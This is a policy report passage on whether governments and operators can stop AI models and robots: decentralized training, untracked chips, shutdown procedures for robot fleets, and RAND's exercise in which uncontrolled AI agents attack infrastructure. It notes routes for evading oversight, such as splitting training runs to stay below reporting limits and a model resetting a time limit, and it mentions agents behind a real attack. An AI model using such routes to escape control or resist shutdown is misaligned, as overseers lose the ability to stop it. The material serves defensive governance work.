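Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, trained a 72-billion-parameter language model over ordinary internet links. Participants could join or leave at any time, and the organizers expected each to have at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips. Each round of training worked like this:

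1. Every participant trained its own full copy of the model for 30 steps on its share of the text.
2. It calculated how its copy had changed, selected the 64 largest changes in each group of 4,096, and rounded them to 2 bits each. This reduced the data it had to send more than 146-fold. It carried the rest of the changes over to later rounds.
3. A checking program scored the contributions and picked the best. Every participant downloaded these and applied their average to the shared model.

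The run had slightly more participants than it needed, so another could quickly replace any that dropped out. Unplugging one participant would have had as little effect as unplugging one server in a service with failover. But all the updates passed through storage accounts at one company, Cloudflare. If Cloudflare had closed the accounts, training would have stopped at least until the participants found another service.

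The finished model scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 65.6 percent for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B. It did somewhat worse on several other tests, but Meta had trained its model on nearly twice as much text. LLaMA-2 came out in July 2023, so the best model trained in this open way was more than two and a half years behind. Downloadable models, most of which come from companies with large data centers, lag much less.

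*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says it is unclear whether such training can keep up with the leading models, but warns that if it continues to scale, large training runs could become hard to detect within a decade. The paper also says developers could avoid notice more simply by splitting a run among several cloud providers, so that each part stays below the size the providers must report. It cites a RAND calculation that the 5.8 × 10²³ arithmetic operations used to train the language model BLOOM could appear as 58 separate runs of 10²² operations each.

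Governments could respond by limiting how much memory an unmonitored group of chips may have, or by asking internet providers to look for unusual data transfers. Barnett suggests both but thinks a skilled adversary might be able to disguise the transfers.

### Chips that nobody tracks

Barnett notes that relatively few large data centers still hold the vast majority of the world's AI chips, weighted by performance. But the number in smaller countries is growing rapidly, and even a small share of the world's chips can be a large number. Smuggled chips are especially hard to find because they may leave no formal records. Governments may also stockpile chips before a ban, or refuse to let rivals inspect those in military data centers.

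The Center for a New American Security estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. Running the compressed version of K3.1 Pro would take at least 18 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, so even 10,000 such chips could run more than 500 copies. Training a new leading model on them would be much harder, because their owners would have to gather most of them in one place or make distributed training work far better than it does now.

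### Barnett's fifteen pathways

Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, lists 15 developments that could cost governments their ability to restrain AI. He has in mind a plan in which governments ban training runs above a certain size and gather all large groups of AI chips in monitored data centers. He rates how hard it would be to reverse each development:

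| Rating | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible to reverse | Better training methods; new kinds of AI, or models that gain ability by running longer; creation of a catastrophically dangerous model; release of such a model; release of models that can survive without human help |
| Difficult | Existing chips that governments can't track; new chips that they can't track; distributed training; failure of limits on research; society's dependence on AI; geopolitical changes |
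| Reversible | Ways around chip monitoring; AI companies' political influence; states' refusal to allow inspections; lack of enforcement |

Most of the developments in the top row involve knowledge or files, which nobody can take back. Better training methods also make every untracked chip more useful. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Suppose a dangerous model takes 10,000 chips to train today. Training it in the same time on eight chips would require methods 1,250 times as efficient. Methods would improve that much in about six and a half years at the slower rate and in less than two at the faster one.

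The ratings are one researcher's judgment, and Barnett acknowledges that nobody knows how much spread would be too much. He argues that governments should therefore act early. If they wait for clear evidence, they may lose the option to act, whereas acting too soon risks spending money on chip tracking they don't need.

Robots are not on his list, but they would probably belong in the middle row with untracked chips. Recalling a million privately owned robots would be slow, but people can find and inspect each one, and robots eventually wear out.

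### More robots, more makers and less need for a network

Cutting a robot's connection won't stop it if all its AI runs on board. Google DeepMind already sells a model that can run this way. Such a robot can still have a remote stop, but the maker has to build it in and the signal has to reach the robot.

Waiting for a robot's battery to run out is also becoming a less dependable way to stop it. In July 2025 the Chinese company UBTech showed a humanoid, the Walker S2, that swaps its own battery in about three minutes. It still needs charged batteries and a station to charge them, so people can stop it by cutting power to the station and removing the spares.

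Larger fleets make it harder to disable robots one by one. If 1,000 teams could each find and disable a robot every half hour, they would need eight hours to disable all 16,000 humanoids built in 2025. If factories reach the 3 million a year that Denain and Rivière consider achievable by the end of 2030, disabling one year's output would take the same teams about two months of round-the-clock work.

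The number of makers affects how many companies have to cooperate in a remote stop. In November 2025 China's economic planning agency counted more than 150 humanoid makers in the country. For now, the two largest account for most shipments, so a government could reach most new humanoids through two companies, if those companies can send a stop command to robots they have sold. If the smaller makers grow, or some go bankrupt and shut down their servers, there may be many robots that no company can reach.

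### Trends that make stopping easier

Some changes strengthen R2 and D1. The economics of training still favor very large data centers, which are easy to find. Barnett wants governments to reinforce this concentration by limiting direct sales of AI chips to small buyers and encouraging those buyers to rent computing power over the internet. He also proposes that new chips report their location and stop working if they can't.

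A larger fleet is not necessarily harder to stop. A robotaxi company that grows from 1,000 cars to 10,000 can still stop them all with one command, though it needs more people to clear the roads afterward. Ten thousand humanoids owned by separate households would be much harder to stop, even if they were all the same model, because some owners would have turned off the network connection or changed the software.

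Laws are also getting stricter, including the EU's rules on supervising autonomous machines and California's rules on robotaxis. Such rules work best on companies that want to keep selling in those markets. They do little about robots that people import privately or modify, and no similar rule can control a model that someone has already downloaded.

### Four combinations of control and hardware

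Control is central if one operator can stop every copy or machine. Hardware is central if the machines stand at a few large sites. The table gives a real example of each combination:

| | Central hardware | Dispersed hardware |
|---|---|---|
| **Central control** | Claude Fable 5: Anthropic switched it off worldwide within hours | Apollo Go's robotaxis in Wuhan: one company could suspend the service, but people had to move stalled cars |
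| **Dispersed control** | Kimi K3.1 Pro on rented servers: each cloud provider can shut down the copies it finds on its own machines | Self-guided drones in Ukraine, and small downloadable models on home computers: people have to find each machine |

A command may be enough to stop a system that is centrally controlled. If the command fails and the hardware is also centralized, people can cut the power. Fable had both central control and central hardware, but a self-guided drone has neither.

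Publishing a model's weights disperses control of it at once, but the hardware that can run it disperses more slowly, as people make models smaller and home computers improve. Robots that work outside a single building start with dispersed hardware, and control of them also disperses if their owners run them without the maker's servers. The hardest cases for both robots and software therefore combine dispersed hardware with dispersed control. They still differ in that software can copy itself and a drone can hurt people directly.

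### A fleet that keeps working when its planner is cut off

Many robots will fall between these cells. Suppose a company has 200 humanoids in a warehouse, and a large model running in two data centers plans their work. If the connection fails, a smaller model on each robot continues the task. If the company needs to stop the fleet, the right first step depends on where the danger comes from.

If the planner is dangerous, cutting the connection stops the robots from receiving its instructions. The onboard models may be harmless and finish stacking boxes. The company still has to shut down the planner in both data centers, because failover would keep it running if only one shut it down, and it might have access to other machines.

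If the robots' onboard model is dangerous, perhaps after a faulty update, cutting their connection is a mistake. The model would still control the robots, and the operator could no longer send a stop command.

A company that doesn't know which model is at fault could take these steps:

1. Cancel the planner's permission to command the robots, but keep the operator's own channel open.
2. Order every robot to park, and check through the building's cameras which ones obey.
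3. Cut motor power to the parked robots through a circuit that neither model can change.
4. Turn off the battery chargers and lock away the charged spares.
5. Shut down every copy of the planner.
6. Disconnect the network last, once the operator no longer needs it to reach the robots.

The fourth step matters if some robots ignore the order to park and staff can't get near them. Suppose all 200 ignore it, a full battery lasts three hours, and the robots' charge levels are spread evenly from empty to full. Without recharging, a third of them stop within an hour and the rest within three. If they can swap batteries and have 100 charged spares, the spares add 300 robot-hours to the 300 left in the robots. If the robots shared that total equally, the whole fleet could run for about three hours. But a single robot with all the spares could run for more than 12 days.

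The company could also put a time limit on the onboard model. For example, each robot might need new permission from the operator every ten minutes and return to its dock when the permission expired. A short network fault would not interrupt work, while a deliberate cut would send the robots back within ten minutes. A separate circuit would have to keep the time and cut the motors of any robot that failed to return, because a model that could reset the clock could ignore the limit. But any network failure longer than ten minutes would send all 200 robots to their docks at once.

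### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

The warehouse company at least knows that the robots are its own, but governments may face an attack through many companies' machines without knowing who is behind it. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise about such an attack, which RAND ran four times with different people. Participants played the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis.

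The exercise had two turns. In the first, a cyberattack hit driverless cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, and 26 people died in Los Angeles. Other countries reported similar attacks, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, participants learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack. The agents had spread worldwide and were taking over factories.

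The main difficulty was identifying the attacker. If China had launched the attack, participants considered it an act of war and wanted to deter further moves, for example around Taiwan. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's help to lock down networks before the AI spread further. They thought the United States could hardly do both at once. The scenario's delay in identifying the attacker is realistic, given how long OpenAI took to trace the Hugging Face attack to its own agents.

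Participants therefore looked for measures that would make sense whoever the attacker was. They suggested strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure, isolating data centers that might be compromised, and planning how to neutralize dangerous robots, drones and vehicles.

In all four runs, participants doubted that the United States could shut down such machines on a large scale. They would have preferred to stop only the riskiest ones, but they didn't know which machines were vulnerable. The government would need help from the companies that make and operate the machines, and many of the manufacturers are abroad. Some participants wanted physical shutdown switches, because a compromised machine might ignore a command sent to its software. Others worried that putting such switches in many networked products could threaten security and civil rights.

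In two runs, participants discussed what to ask of the public. Some thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves. This would be R2 without the manufacturer's help. Others objected that people might wreck equipment the country needed to recover. Participants in one run also pointed out that the AI had probably compromised ordinary communications, so officials might not be able to coordinate with companies or other governments.

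The exercise can't show how likely such an attack is, because the scenario assumed that the AI had already spread. Each run lasted about two hours, and of the 50 participants, 33 were analysts from RAND or elsewhere and only seven were current or former senior officials. But the officials would lack the same information about robots even if the details of the scenario changed. Before any attack, a government could record which makers can stop their robots remotely, how many robots each can reach, and whom to call at night.
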